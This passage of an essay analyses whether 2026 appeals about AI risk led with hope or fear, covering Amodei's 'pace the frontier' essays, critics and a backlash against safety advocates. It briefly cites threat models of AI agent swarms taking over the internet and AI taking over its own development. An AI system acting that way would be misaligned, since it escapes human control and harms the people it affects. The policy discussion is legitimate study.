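The polling weakens Albergotti's idea that fear is a poor way to get people's attention, but people who pay attention don't necessarily agree. They can think about AI every day and still want companies to build it faster, or be alarmed and have no opinion about a treaty. Some of the response may also have been to the messenger, because a researcher who gives up a well-paid job has a credibility that a think tank doesn't.

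Many commentators disliked the new mood. In *Fear Is Not an Argument*, the computer scientist Lemire (2026) called the claim that AI might soon kill everyone vague and unfalsifiable, and recalled the fuss over the Year 2000 bug. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, thought anxiety about AI was rational but called the ten days of debate after Coxon's resignation absurd and irresponsible. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who has warned about AI for years, had already told Fortune in August that giving in to fear was the worst kind of response (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*).

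Three days after Coxon resigned, Albergotti (2026) returned to the subject in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, arguing that blindly believing people who say AI could kill everyone means missing real risks, such as economic or social upheaval as AI changes how people work and communicate. His objection had moved from what persuades people to what deserves their attention. His contrast between extinction and economic or social upheaval does not fit Plan A well, because Plan A sets out to solve five problems that include mass unemployment, although it ranks unemployment below loss of control, concentration of power and world war.

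Some critics on the left reject the hopeful story about AI as well as the frightening one. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, wrote that people offered a choice between AI apocalypse and AI redemption are being asked to ignore data centres and AI weapons while technology executives get very rich. Plan A offers both stories and includes many more data centres, so adding prosperity to its warning about extinction would not satisfy a reader like this.

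### Amodei's call to pace the frontier

The most prominent appeal of the autumn, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), described the benefits of AI before calling on the industry to make AI more capable at a slower pace. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. He also wrote that his father had died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and that he himself had survived a cancer that nobody could have treated fifty years ago.

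His reasons for slowing down all concerned danger. He said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face incident had also convinced him that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The benefits explained why he wanted to build AI at all, and showed readers that he wasn't hostile to it. Kokotajlo had presented the same two ideas in the same order for Semafor in July.

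Amodei asked for much less than Plan A. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and he promised that progress would "still seem fast". His three steps were to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, to coordinate among democratic countries, and then to seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He also agreed with Tabarrok that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, and compared such a pause to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he thinks today's models are advanced enough for extra time to be useful.

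Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, as Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Karpf agreed that the race encourages the worst outcomes, but he didn't want the person winning it to set the speed. Anthropic was preparing to go public and telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market. Karpf cared more about who would have the power to decide than about whether Amodei opened with hope or fear.

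More suspicious critics thought the warnings were a trick to raise share prices or get small competitors banned. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replied that Amodei was already discussing the danger in 2013, before he worked in the technology industry. He also cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. This is good evidence that the companies did not invent the fear, but it doesn't address Karpf's criticism, because Karpf was willing to assume that Amodei was sincere.

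### The backlash, and hope as an argument for speed

Attacks on safety advocates spiked straight after Coxon's resignation. Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts from Twitter and identified dozens of accounts that promoted them. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism (a charity movement with close ties to AI safety) a "doomer cult", linking safety to the "woke left", and criticising the evaluator METR. President Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX".

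Johnston traced much of this activity to accounts connected with the AI industry, its political groups and the White House, though he also found active critics with no known ties. He chose accounts that were spreading these attacks, so his analysis can show who was spreading them but not how many people agreed. He admits that well-funded groups are promoting the warnings too.

A more cheerful message would probably not have prevented the backlash. Amodei's essay opened with cures and abundance, yet Johnston thinks it likely turned the critics' attention to METR. Most of the attacks Johnston describes concerned the advocates' politics, funding and friends, which opening with prosperity would not change.

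Optimism about AI also appeals to people who want no slowdown. In *The death of humanity*, published in Fortune in October, Messer (2026) wrote that humanity was not about to die, that everyone who said it was had something to sell, and that "the most magical age in human history" was arriving. Plan A also predicts an age of wonders, but a reader who hears only about the wonders, and not about the danger, has no reason to accept a delay. This seriously limits Albergotti's July idea, whichever message people prefer to read.

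By November some writers were deliberately leading with fear. The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman made his name with hopeful books, including one in favour of a basic income. Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, wrote that he used to think young researchers who worried about rogue AI were wasting their talent. He changed his mind because the reasonable-sounding sceptics kept being wrong, while the people who said insane things about AI had been right for ten years. He asked readers to trust that record more than any picture of the future. If a good track record is what persuades people, a badly wrong growth forecast in *Plan A* would make its warnings less persuasive too.

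Amodei (2026) also opened *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* with medicine, recalling that he started out as a biologist who hoped to find better treatments for diseases that had affected his family. He then proposed American laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pace the most advanced systems. He still rejected a pause, partly because of the benefits he expected from AI. The hopes that made his call for caution sound reasonable were therefore also a reason for him to refuse the longer delay that Plan A recommends.

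| Date in 2026 | Appeal | What comes first | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September | Coxon's resignation | Danger | AI companies are acting irresponsibly |
| 11 September | Albergotti | The danger of fear itself | Pay more attention to economic and social upheaval |
| Mid-September | Amodei | Cures and abundance, then danger | Slow the growth of AI capabilities |
| 16 October | Messer | Abundance | Distrust the warnings |
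| 11 November | Bregman | Danger | Listen to the forecasters who have been right |
| November | Amodei | Better medicine, then danger | Pass speed limits, but don't pause |

Everyone in the table who wanted AI developers to be more careful cited danger as the reason. Amodei put prosperity first, but as a reason to build AI, and Messer used it as a reason not to worry.

Governments took some precautions. Amodei's November essay credits the White House with agreeing to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and with an accord on superintelligence that recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. These steps are much more modest than a treaty that puts inspectors in every large data centre, but the administration agreed to them even though its president had called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax.

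### Kokotajlo turns to American regulation

The AI Futures Project was changing its approach before Coxon resigned. By late July, Kokotajlo wanted the United States to regulate at home first. In early August, he told Lawfare that he might regret writing a scenario in which almost nothing important happens before the deal with China. He expected domestic rules to be easier to pass, because many Americans want them whatever China does, and he expected them to make a deal more likely. In mid-August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) mentioned that the group had already published a blog post on domestic regulation.

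Kokotajlo also had doubts about presenting AI as a race with China, a separate issue from the choice between hope and fear. Richard Ngo had argued that the group was accidentally strengthening a harmful story. Kokotajlo had used the story because policymakers in Washington already believed it, and he wanted to start from their views. He now thought Ngo might be right that it was better to reject it, because nobody would win the race if everyone lost control of the AI.

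Frazier asked why anyone should delay something that might solve every problem, which gave Kokotajlo a chance to lead with prosperity. Kokotajlo agreed that people should build superintelligence eventually, then talked about losing control, a power grab by whichever company built it first, and the risk of a world war. He brought up "abundance for everyone" only when Frazier asked for his final thoughts, to explain that life would still change enormously during the slowdown.
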